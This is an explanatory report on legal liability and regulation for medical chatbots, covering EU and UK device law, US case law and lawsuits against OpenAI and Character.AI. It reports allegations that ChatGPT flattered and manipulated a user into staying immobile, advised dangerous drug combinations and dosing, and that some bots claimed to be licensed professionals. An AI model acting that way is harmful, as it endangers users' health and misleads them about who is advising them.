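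The American Hospital Association sent its own recommendations on the final day, according to its *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight in *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*. The FDA may take a long time to act on any of this. Covington notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance came years later.

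### When the EU and the UK require a check

Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies to a product also depends on the purpose its maker intends. The regulation defines that purpose by the label, the instructions, the advertising and the maker's clinical evaluation, so EU regulators have less room than the FDA to infer it from a product's design. A chatbot that its maker offers as a general assistant will usually fall outside the regulation, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

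If the maker offers a chatbot for a medical purpose, the European rules are stricter in one respect, because they have no equivalent of the American exemption for doctors' software. Rule 11 of the regulation puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, whether a doctor or a patient reads the information. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority designates, must assess the product before sale. A chatbot sold to tell people whether to go to hospital would almost certainly need this assessment.

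Under the AI Act, makers of AI devices that need assessment by a notified body will have to use training data that are relevant and, as far as possible, free of errors. This is the nearest thing to a legal duty to check medical training text. The requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2027, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed it to August 2, 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed to relax Rule 11 and reduce the overlap between medical device law and the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, chatbots have had to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI, but that rule does not require a medical check.

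When OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to its first users in January, it left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Medical device rules may have been one reason, but privacy law could explain the exclusion equally well.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces older rules, from 2002. They put much medical software in the lowest class, where the maker declares that its own product complies and registers it with the MHRA. An approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, assesses only products in the higher classes. The government plans to move more software into those classes.

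In March 2023, the MHRA said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model someone has adapted or directed towards medical purposes is likely to be one. On that reading, a British company that builds a symptom checker on a general-purpose model has to comply with device law, while the model's developer does not, even if people ask the developer's own chatbot the same questions.

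## Who can be held liable for a wrong answer

Device law, where it applies, requires a company to check its product before anyone uses it. Liability law applies after someone has been hurt and sues, when a court decides whether the defendant's carelessness or defective product caused the injury. The law requires few checks between a study and a chatbot's answer, so lawsuits may lead to some. American courts have decided many cases about wrong information in print, but hardly any about chatbots.

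### The mushroom guide

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts ate wild mushrooms they had judged safe using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, G.P. Putnam's Sons, alleging that the book was misleading about the most deadly species. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the text.

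In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Putnam. Judge Sneed's opinion treats product liability and negligence separately. Under strict product liability, a company pays for injuries from a defective product even if it took every possible precaution. Sneed held that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas are not. He feared that people would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for every harmful mistake.

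A negligence claim requires a legal duty to take care. Sneed found that a publisher's role did not oblige it to investigate whether an author's statements were accurate. Earlier courts had refused to create such a duty, and he thought the First Amendment, which protects free speech, weighed against one. He also rejected a duty to warn readers, because Putnam couldn't have known what to warn them about without first checking the book.

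Bexis (2023), who blogs about drug and device litigation, calls *Winter* the most widely followed decision of its kind. The Ninth Circuit, which decided *Winter*, relied on it again in *Sinai v. Mitchell Books*, a 1993 case about car repair manuals. Several of the older cases concern health. A nursing student injured by a constipation remedy described in a textbook lost a suit against its publisher. The estate of Patricia Smith, who died in 1977 while following a liquid protein diet from a book, also lost on appeal against the book's publisher.

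Some of the rule's limits matter for chatbots. Courts treat aeronautical charts as products because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass. Sneed accepted this and suggested that a computer program might also count as a product if it fails to work as designed. He made the remark only in passing, in 1991, but people suing AI companies are likely to quote it. A publisher can also take on a duty voluntarily. A court once held that the owner of *Good Housekeeping* could be liable for a defective product because it had examined the product and given it a seal of guarantee. The publisher protected in *Winter* had no part in writing the book, and the book's authors weren't defendants.

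### What this means for journals and guideline makers

A patient harmed by a false trial would probably lose a suit against the journal that published it. The patient could argue that the journal took on a duty by advertising peer review, but reviewers rarely see the patient data, and a journal doesn't guarantee that an article is true. A journal that claimed its staff had verified every patient record would be easier to sue, so publishers have a stronger legal incentive to avoid such claims than to check articles carefully.

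A journal may be easier to hold liable once it knows that an article is false. Sneed noted that a plaintiff who alleged intentional misrepresentation might have a stronger argument than the mushroom enthusiasts had. An editor who has proof of fabricated data and leaves the article unmarked for two years is in a worse legal position than Putnam was, although delay alone is not fraud.

Guideline panels write their own recommendations, so they can't rely on *Winter* as easily. Courts have disagreed about whether organisations that set standards are liable. Sneed cites a New York decision that a truck association wasn't liable for injuries from products built to its standards. But in 1996 the New Jersey Supreme Court held the American Association of Blood Banks partly responsible for William Snyder's HIV infection, which he got from contaminated blood products during heart surgery in 1984. The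 association had set the standards that blood banks followed, and had resisted a screening test that might have caught the infected donation. Snyder's case is the closest to one about a medical guideline, but few courts have followed it.

Suing the government is harder. Federal law lets people claim for the negligence of federal employees, but excludes claims based on misrepresentation or policy judgements. Both exclusions would probably bar a claim by a parent who relied on the CDC's rewritten autism page.

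In ordinary medicine, patients rarely need to sue a journal or a panel because they can sue the doctor, who should have noticed that the advice didn't fit their case. A person who follows a chatbot's answer at home has no doctor to sue, which leaves the company that produced the answer.

### When no doctor stands in between

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company normally meets its duty to warn patients by giving adequate warnings to the prescribing doctor. The doctor must then tell the patient what matters, and a patient who wasn't told about a serious risk can sue the doctor for malpractice. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* gives two reasons for the doctrine. A doctor can turn a warning about a whole population into advice for one person, and companies once had no practical way to reach patients directly.

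*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) explains how the doctrine works when AI gives the advice, using the example of a patient who takes verapamil, a heart and blood pressure drug, and asks about Paxlovid, a COVID-19 treatment. One ingredient of Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil, so the patient's blood pressure can fall dangerously. In a 2024 study, ChatGPT reported no interaction between the two.

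If a hospital's software made that mistake while advising a doctor, the doctor ought to catch it. The software maker could argue that its duty to warn ended with the doctor, though that argument is weaker if the doctor can't see how the program reached its answer. If the patient asks a chatbot at home, no doctor is involved, so that reason for shielding the maker no longer applies.

Courts worked out much of this reasoning before chatbots existed. In 1970, a nurse at a public clinic in Texas gave an oral polio vaccine to a baby, Anita Reyes, who then developed polio. No doctor had considered whether the vaccine suited her. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a federal appeals court held that the manufacturer therefore had a duty to warn the family directly. A chatbot user is in a similar position, although a chatbot's answer, unlike a vaccine, may not be a product. Etkin and Joralemon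 accept that courts haven't settled whether product liability, negligence or another legal theory applies to the AI company.

#### Whether doctors have to ask about chatbots

Etkin and Joralemon think clinicians may soon have a legal duty to ask patients about AI advice. Malpractice law holds doctors to the standard of a reasonably prudent doctor in the same specialty. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, already requires them to list everything a patient takes, including supplements. That list should include any pill taken on a chatbot's advice, but it can miss a medicine the patient has stopped taking or is thinking of starting, and a diagnosis the patient has already accepted.

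They recommend routinely asking patients whether they have used a chatbot for advice on symptoms or medicines. Patients may not bring it up. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI, while 30% believed that most of their patients used it.

A duty for doctors to ask patients about chatbot use is a prediction about where the law is going, and no court appears to have imposed one. While few doctors ask, it is hard to call a doctor negligent for not asking, but not asking will become riskier if the question becomes routine. It is probably worth asking anyway, since it takes ten seconds, but it can't help people whom a chatbot has persuaded to stay at home.

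### The suits against OpenAI

The accounts below of what ChatGPT did are allegations from legal complaints. No court appears to have ruled on whether they are true or whether OpenAI is liable.

#### Scott Winters

Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on July 22, 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. His complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, quotes many of the messages he received from GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time.

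| Date | What Winters alleges |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | ChatGPT explains the numbness in his thigh and tells him to consult a healthcare provider |
| February–March 2025 | It interprets a prostate test and sets doses for two supplements, and its reminders to see a professional become rarer |
| June 8, 2025 | He becomes too dizzy to finish a sermon. Emergency staff say he appears stable, and ChatGPT tells him to take it easy |
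| June 2025 | ChatGPT diagnoses dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control heart rate and blood pressure, and praises him for resting in a recliner while people at his church urge him to go to hospital |
| About two weeks before the emergency | It suggests staying in the recliner, and says his condition would be serious only after 8 to 10 more episodes |
| Hours before the emergency | It tells him that tenderness in his groin is "not something dangerous" |
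| July 13, 2025 | Hospital doctors find massive blood clots in both lungs and attribute them to his lack of movement |

Winters makes eight claims. Four allege defective design and inadequate warnings, each under both strict liability and negligence. He objects to design features including ChatGPT's flattery, its memory of earlier conversations, its expressions of sympathy, and its lack of an automatic stop in a medical emergency. He alleges that ChatGPT used his religious faith to keep him in the recliner, at one point calling his exercises "a form of worship".

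He also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, of unfair business practices and of invading his privacy by manipulating how he thought about his health. A separate claim against Altman alleges that he took over the safety work before GPT-4o's release and rushed it.

Winters is seeking damages. He also wants the court to make ChatGPT refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment, and to suspend ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. Refusing all such questions would prevent correct answers as well as ones like those he describes.

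Parts of the complaint seem to come from other cases. One passage refers to a fatal injury, though Winters survived, and another to conspiratorial beliefs, which he doesn't claim to have had. The complaint also cites the Mount Sinai triage test, but that test covered ChatGPT Health on a later model, so it can't show what GPT-4o did in his case. The messages quoted in the complaint are much better evidence, if they are complete.

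OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it in place of medical care, according to Quartz (2026). He pointed to the company's terms of service and said newer models were better at recognising when someone needs professional help.

#### Sam Nelson

Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died on May 31, 2025, from a combination of alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on May 12, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports their allegation that ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing Xanax and kratom on the day of the overdose and suggested that he could add Benadryl, an antihistamine that causes drowsiness. The family's lawyers also say in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical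 Advice Results in Overdose Death* that ChatGPT told him to go to a dark, quiet room and never told him to get medical help.

Accounts differ on how much ChatGPT warned him. CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* reports the allegation that ChatGPT told him the combination was safe. According to Futurism, ChatGPT said the mixture could be risky but, the parents allege, never said it could kill him. The second version would make it harder to argue that he had no warning, though a user could easily read a mild caution followed by a dosage as permission.

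The parents are suing for product liability and negligence, ABC15 reports. They want damages and, like Winters, a pause in the rollout of ChatGPT Health, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). The same two legal organisations represent both families. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said that the version Nelson used is no longer available. Withdrawing that version protects later users, but a court would still have to decide whether it was defective in 2025.

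#### David Rosenthal, and a death from epilepsy

Rosenthal, a 39-year-old Washington man, claims in a lawsuit that OpenAI broke California law by advising him on treatment. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reported the suit on October 16, 2026. Rosenthal chose to ignore his doctor's advice. He alleges that ChatGPT reassured him about that decision, helped him choose medications and gave him instructions on doses, and that he was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he started consulting it. His case suggests that having a doctor doesn't protect patients much if they trust the chatbot more.

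Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California over her death earlier in the year. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for gradually reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

### Whether anyone is suing over the sources

None of these plaintiffs appears to allege that ChatGPT repeated a particular false study, guideline or web page. Winters comes closest. He asks the court to order OpenAI to tell consumers which data sources it trains its models on and to keep records of those sources that outsiders can audit. But he doesn't blame any specific source for the dysautonomia diagnosis.

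According to Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026), Nelson once told his mother that ChatGPT had access to "everything on the Internet" and so "had to be right". In their case, his parents cite this as evidence of how much he trusted the product, and don't allege that the internet was wrong about kratom.

A user usually can't trace a sentence in an answer to a page in the training data, and *Winter* would protect most publishers of such pages. Better sources might not have helped these plaintiffs much either, since even an accurate article on dysautonomia is no use to a man whose dizziness may have come from blood clots. Only a check of the answers themselves could catch the alleged failures.

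If the plaintiffs win, companies will have reason to add warnings and emergency stops, and perhaps to refuse some questions. A company could do all of this and still train its next model on retracted papers. But the suits could reveal more about the sources companies train on, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents before trial, and those may contain far more than the public summaries of training data.

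### How OpenAI can defend itself

#### Is a chatbot's answer a product?

Strict liability applies only to products, so OpenAI can cite *Winter* to argue that ChatGPT's answers are ideas rather than products. The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of her claims go ahead.

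Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app itself, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Commentators often summarise her order more broadly, as holding that a chatbot is a product. The lack of an emergency stop is a feature of the app, whereas advice to stay in a recliner looks more like an idea. This distinction probably explains why Winters and Nelson's parents concentrate on design, even though the words of the answers allegedly did the harm.

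OpenAI can object that nobody can separate the two, because the alleged defect in a flattering chatbot is what it writes. The plaintiffs can reply that ChatGPT wrote its answers for one user from his own records and symptoms, whereas Putnam sold every reader the same book. This argument seems stronger when an answer sets a dose for one patient than when it explains what dysautonomia is.

*Garcia* settled in January 2026, as Etkin and Joralemon note, so no appeals court reviewed the order. The order doesn't bind courts in California, but more rulings may follow soon. George Mason University (2026) counts seven suits filed there in 2025 that blame OpenAI for users' suicides.

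#### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a fake cancer cure on a forum, an injured reader can sue the user but generally not the forum.

The protection doesn't cover information that the company helped to create. When ChatGPT writes a dosing schedule, no third party wrote it, so OpenAI's claim to immunity looks weak. OpenAI could argue that a model only rearranges what other people wrote or what the user typed. That argument is stronger for a search tool that quotes a web page verbatim than for a new answer that blends dozens of pages. At a 2023 hearing, Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law wouldn't protect AI-generated content, but the Court didn't decide the point.

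In *Garcia*, Conway also didn't decide whether Section 230 gives chatbot companies immunity, because Character Technologies hadn't relied on it when asking her to dismiss the case. Section 230 doesn't apply abroad, so the German court that held Google liable for false AI Overviews in June didn't have to consider it.

#### Free speech

Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment. Conway wasn't prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, though she let the company invoke its users' right to receive information. She could have ruled differently later if the case had continued.

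Other courts have protected individual advice. Ronald Hines, a retired Texas vet, advised pet owners online about animals he had never examined, which state law prohibited. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that applying the ban to him violated his right to free speech. OpenAI could cite that decision against any order to stop answering health questions. The decision helps less against a claim for damages, because people who give careless professional advice have long been liable for the harm it causes, and because Hines had veterinary training, which ChatGPT lacks.

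#### Disclaimers

OpenAI tells users in its terms not to rely on ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment. The terms might protect the company either as a contract that limits what it owes or as a warning that made it unreasonable for users to trust the answers.

The contract argument is doubtful when someone has been injured. In 1963 the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a form in which a hospital patient had agreed not to sue for negligence, because patients who need care can't bargain over such terms. The comparison isn't exact, since people can manage without ChatGPT more easily than without a hospital. Under California law, a manufacturer also can't use a contract to escape strict liability for injuring a consumer.

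The warning argument has worked at least once. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge gave weight to the warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and to the fact that the journalist who received the answer had quickly found that it was. Winters will argue that his case is different because the warnings faded as he relied on ChatGPT more. The only label he mentions is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A graph in his complaint tracks how often the answers directed him to a professional. It fits the fall in disclaimers that Sharma and colleagues measured in AI models generally, but his lawyers made the graph and OpenAI will surely check it.

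#### Causation

A defective product creates liability only if the defect caused the injury. In California, the defect need only have been a substantial factor, so ChatGPT needn't have been the only cause. A California jury can also reduce the damages if the user was partly at fault.

Winters's complaint contains evidence for and against his case. His doctors blamed the clots on immobility, and ChatGPT allegedly told him to stay still. But he was so dizzy he could hardly walk, emergency staff had told him he appeared stable, and his wife, a registered nurse, was among those around him while he was ill. His doctors thought smaller clots might have caused some of the earlier symptoms. If so, sitting in the recliner may not have started the illness, but doctors might have found it if he had gone to hospital earlier.

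In Nelson's case, OpenAI could point to the alcohol and kratom he had taken before he asked about Xanax. His parents could reply that he asked while there was still time to call for help. In California, a law in force since January 2026 bars developers from also arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

### Licensing law

Every American state requires doctors to have a licence. Section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code makes it illegal to practise medicine, try to practise it or claim to practise it without one. If a neighbour had diagnosed Winters with dysautonomia and compared antidepressants for him, the neighbour might well have broken that law.

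It is less obvious that OpenAI did. The state wrote the rule for human practitioners, and a chatbot can't take the exams or apply for a licence. Read literally, the rule might prohibit almost any personal answer about health, however good. But if a company can't legally employ an unlicensed person to give such advice, it shouldn't necessarily be allowed to use software to give it.

Winters uses the licensing rule to support a negligence claim. If a defendant breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, to a person it was meant to protect, California courts presume that the defendant was careless. OpenAI would then have to prove otherwise.

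He also relies on AB 489, a California AI law enforced by state licensing boards. It forbids developers to imply, in a system's advertising or in how it functions, that a licensed human professional is giving the care or advice. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, nearly six months after Winters went to hospital, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could have broken it in his case. It is also narrow, because it covers how a chatbot is presented and not the quality of its advice. A developer whose chatbot calls itself "Dr. Smith, board-certified cardiologist" breaks the law even if the advice is excellent. If the chatbot introduces itself as an AI, the developer probably doesn't break the law even when the chatbot recommends a fatal dose.

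Some states have gone further on mental health. In 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, and set fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada prohibited AI companies from claiming that their systems can provide mental or behavioural healthcare.

States have so far had clearer facts to work with than Winters has. In January, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in what Etkin and Joralemon describe as the first state suit against an AI chatbot company, alleging that some of its bots called themselves licensed mental health professionals while advising minors. Pennsylvania has also sued the company, claiming that its bots posed as real doctors. To prove that a bot falsely claimed to have a licence, a state needs only the transcript, and it doesn't have to show that the advice was wrong or that anyone followed it.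 Character.AI can argue that its users know the characters are fictional, though a teenager in distress may not keep that in mind.

Florida's Attorney General is instead suing OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and under common law. The trade practices law concerns how a company sells its product, so the state needn't prove that ChatGPT practised medicine. For health answers, the question would be whether OpenAI led consumers to think the answers were safer than they are. Either side could then use OpenAI's published test scores as evidence.

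These laws control who may give advice and what a company may claim about it, but none of them sets a standard for the sources behind the advice. Doctors must complete years of training and pass exams to get a licence, and a board can take it away. Banning a chatbot from claiming a licence doesn't subject it to similar checks.

### The new European rules

EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to bring a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It will apply to products placed on the market after that date, while the previous directive, from 1985, continues to cover older ones. The new rules treat software, including AI systems, as a product and count medically recognised psychological injury as harm. Companies can't use their terms of service to exclude liability.

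Europeans currently have less legal protection when a chatbot falls outside medical device law. According to *Emerging shadow health systems*, EU consumer law forbids misleading claims and manipulative design but mainly protects people's economic interests, and there are no standards yet for judging whether a health chatbot is safe.

The mushroom enthusiasts' problem remains under the new directive. Its introductory text excludes information from the definition of a product, so the content of an e-book isn't covered. This follows a 2021 ruling by the EU's highest court about a column in an Austrian newspaper. The column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated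 to the printed paper.

If a chatbot repeated the horseradish tip, the company could argue that its answer was only information. The user could argue that the software was defective because it failed at its intended job and produced a harmful instruction. The directive partly supports both arguments, and European courts will have to choose between them, probably years from now. Companies that often release new models will also have to establish which ones fall under the new rules, since a substantial change can make an old product count as a new one.

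Claimants will find it easier to prove their case than before. A court can presume that a product was defective if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include records of what went into the model. If the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective.
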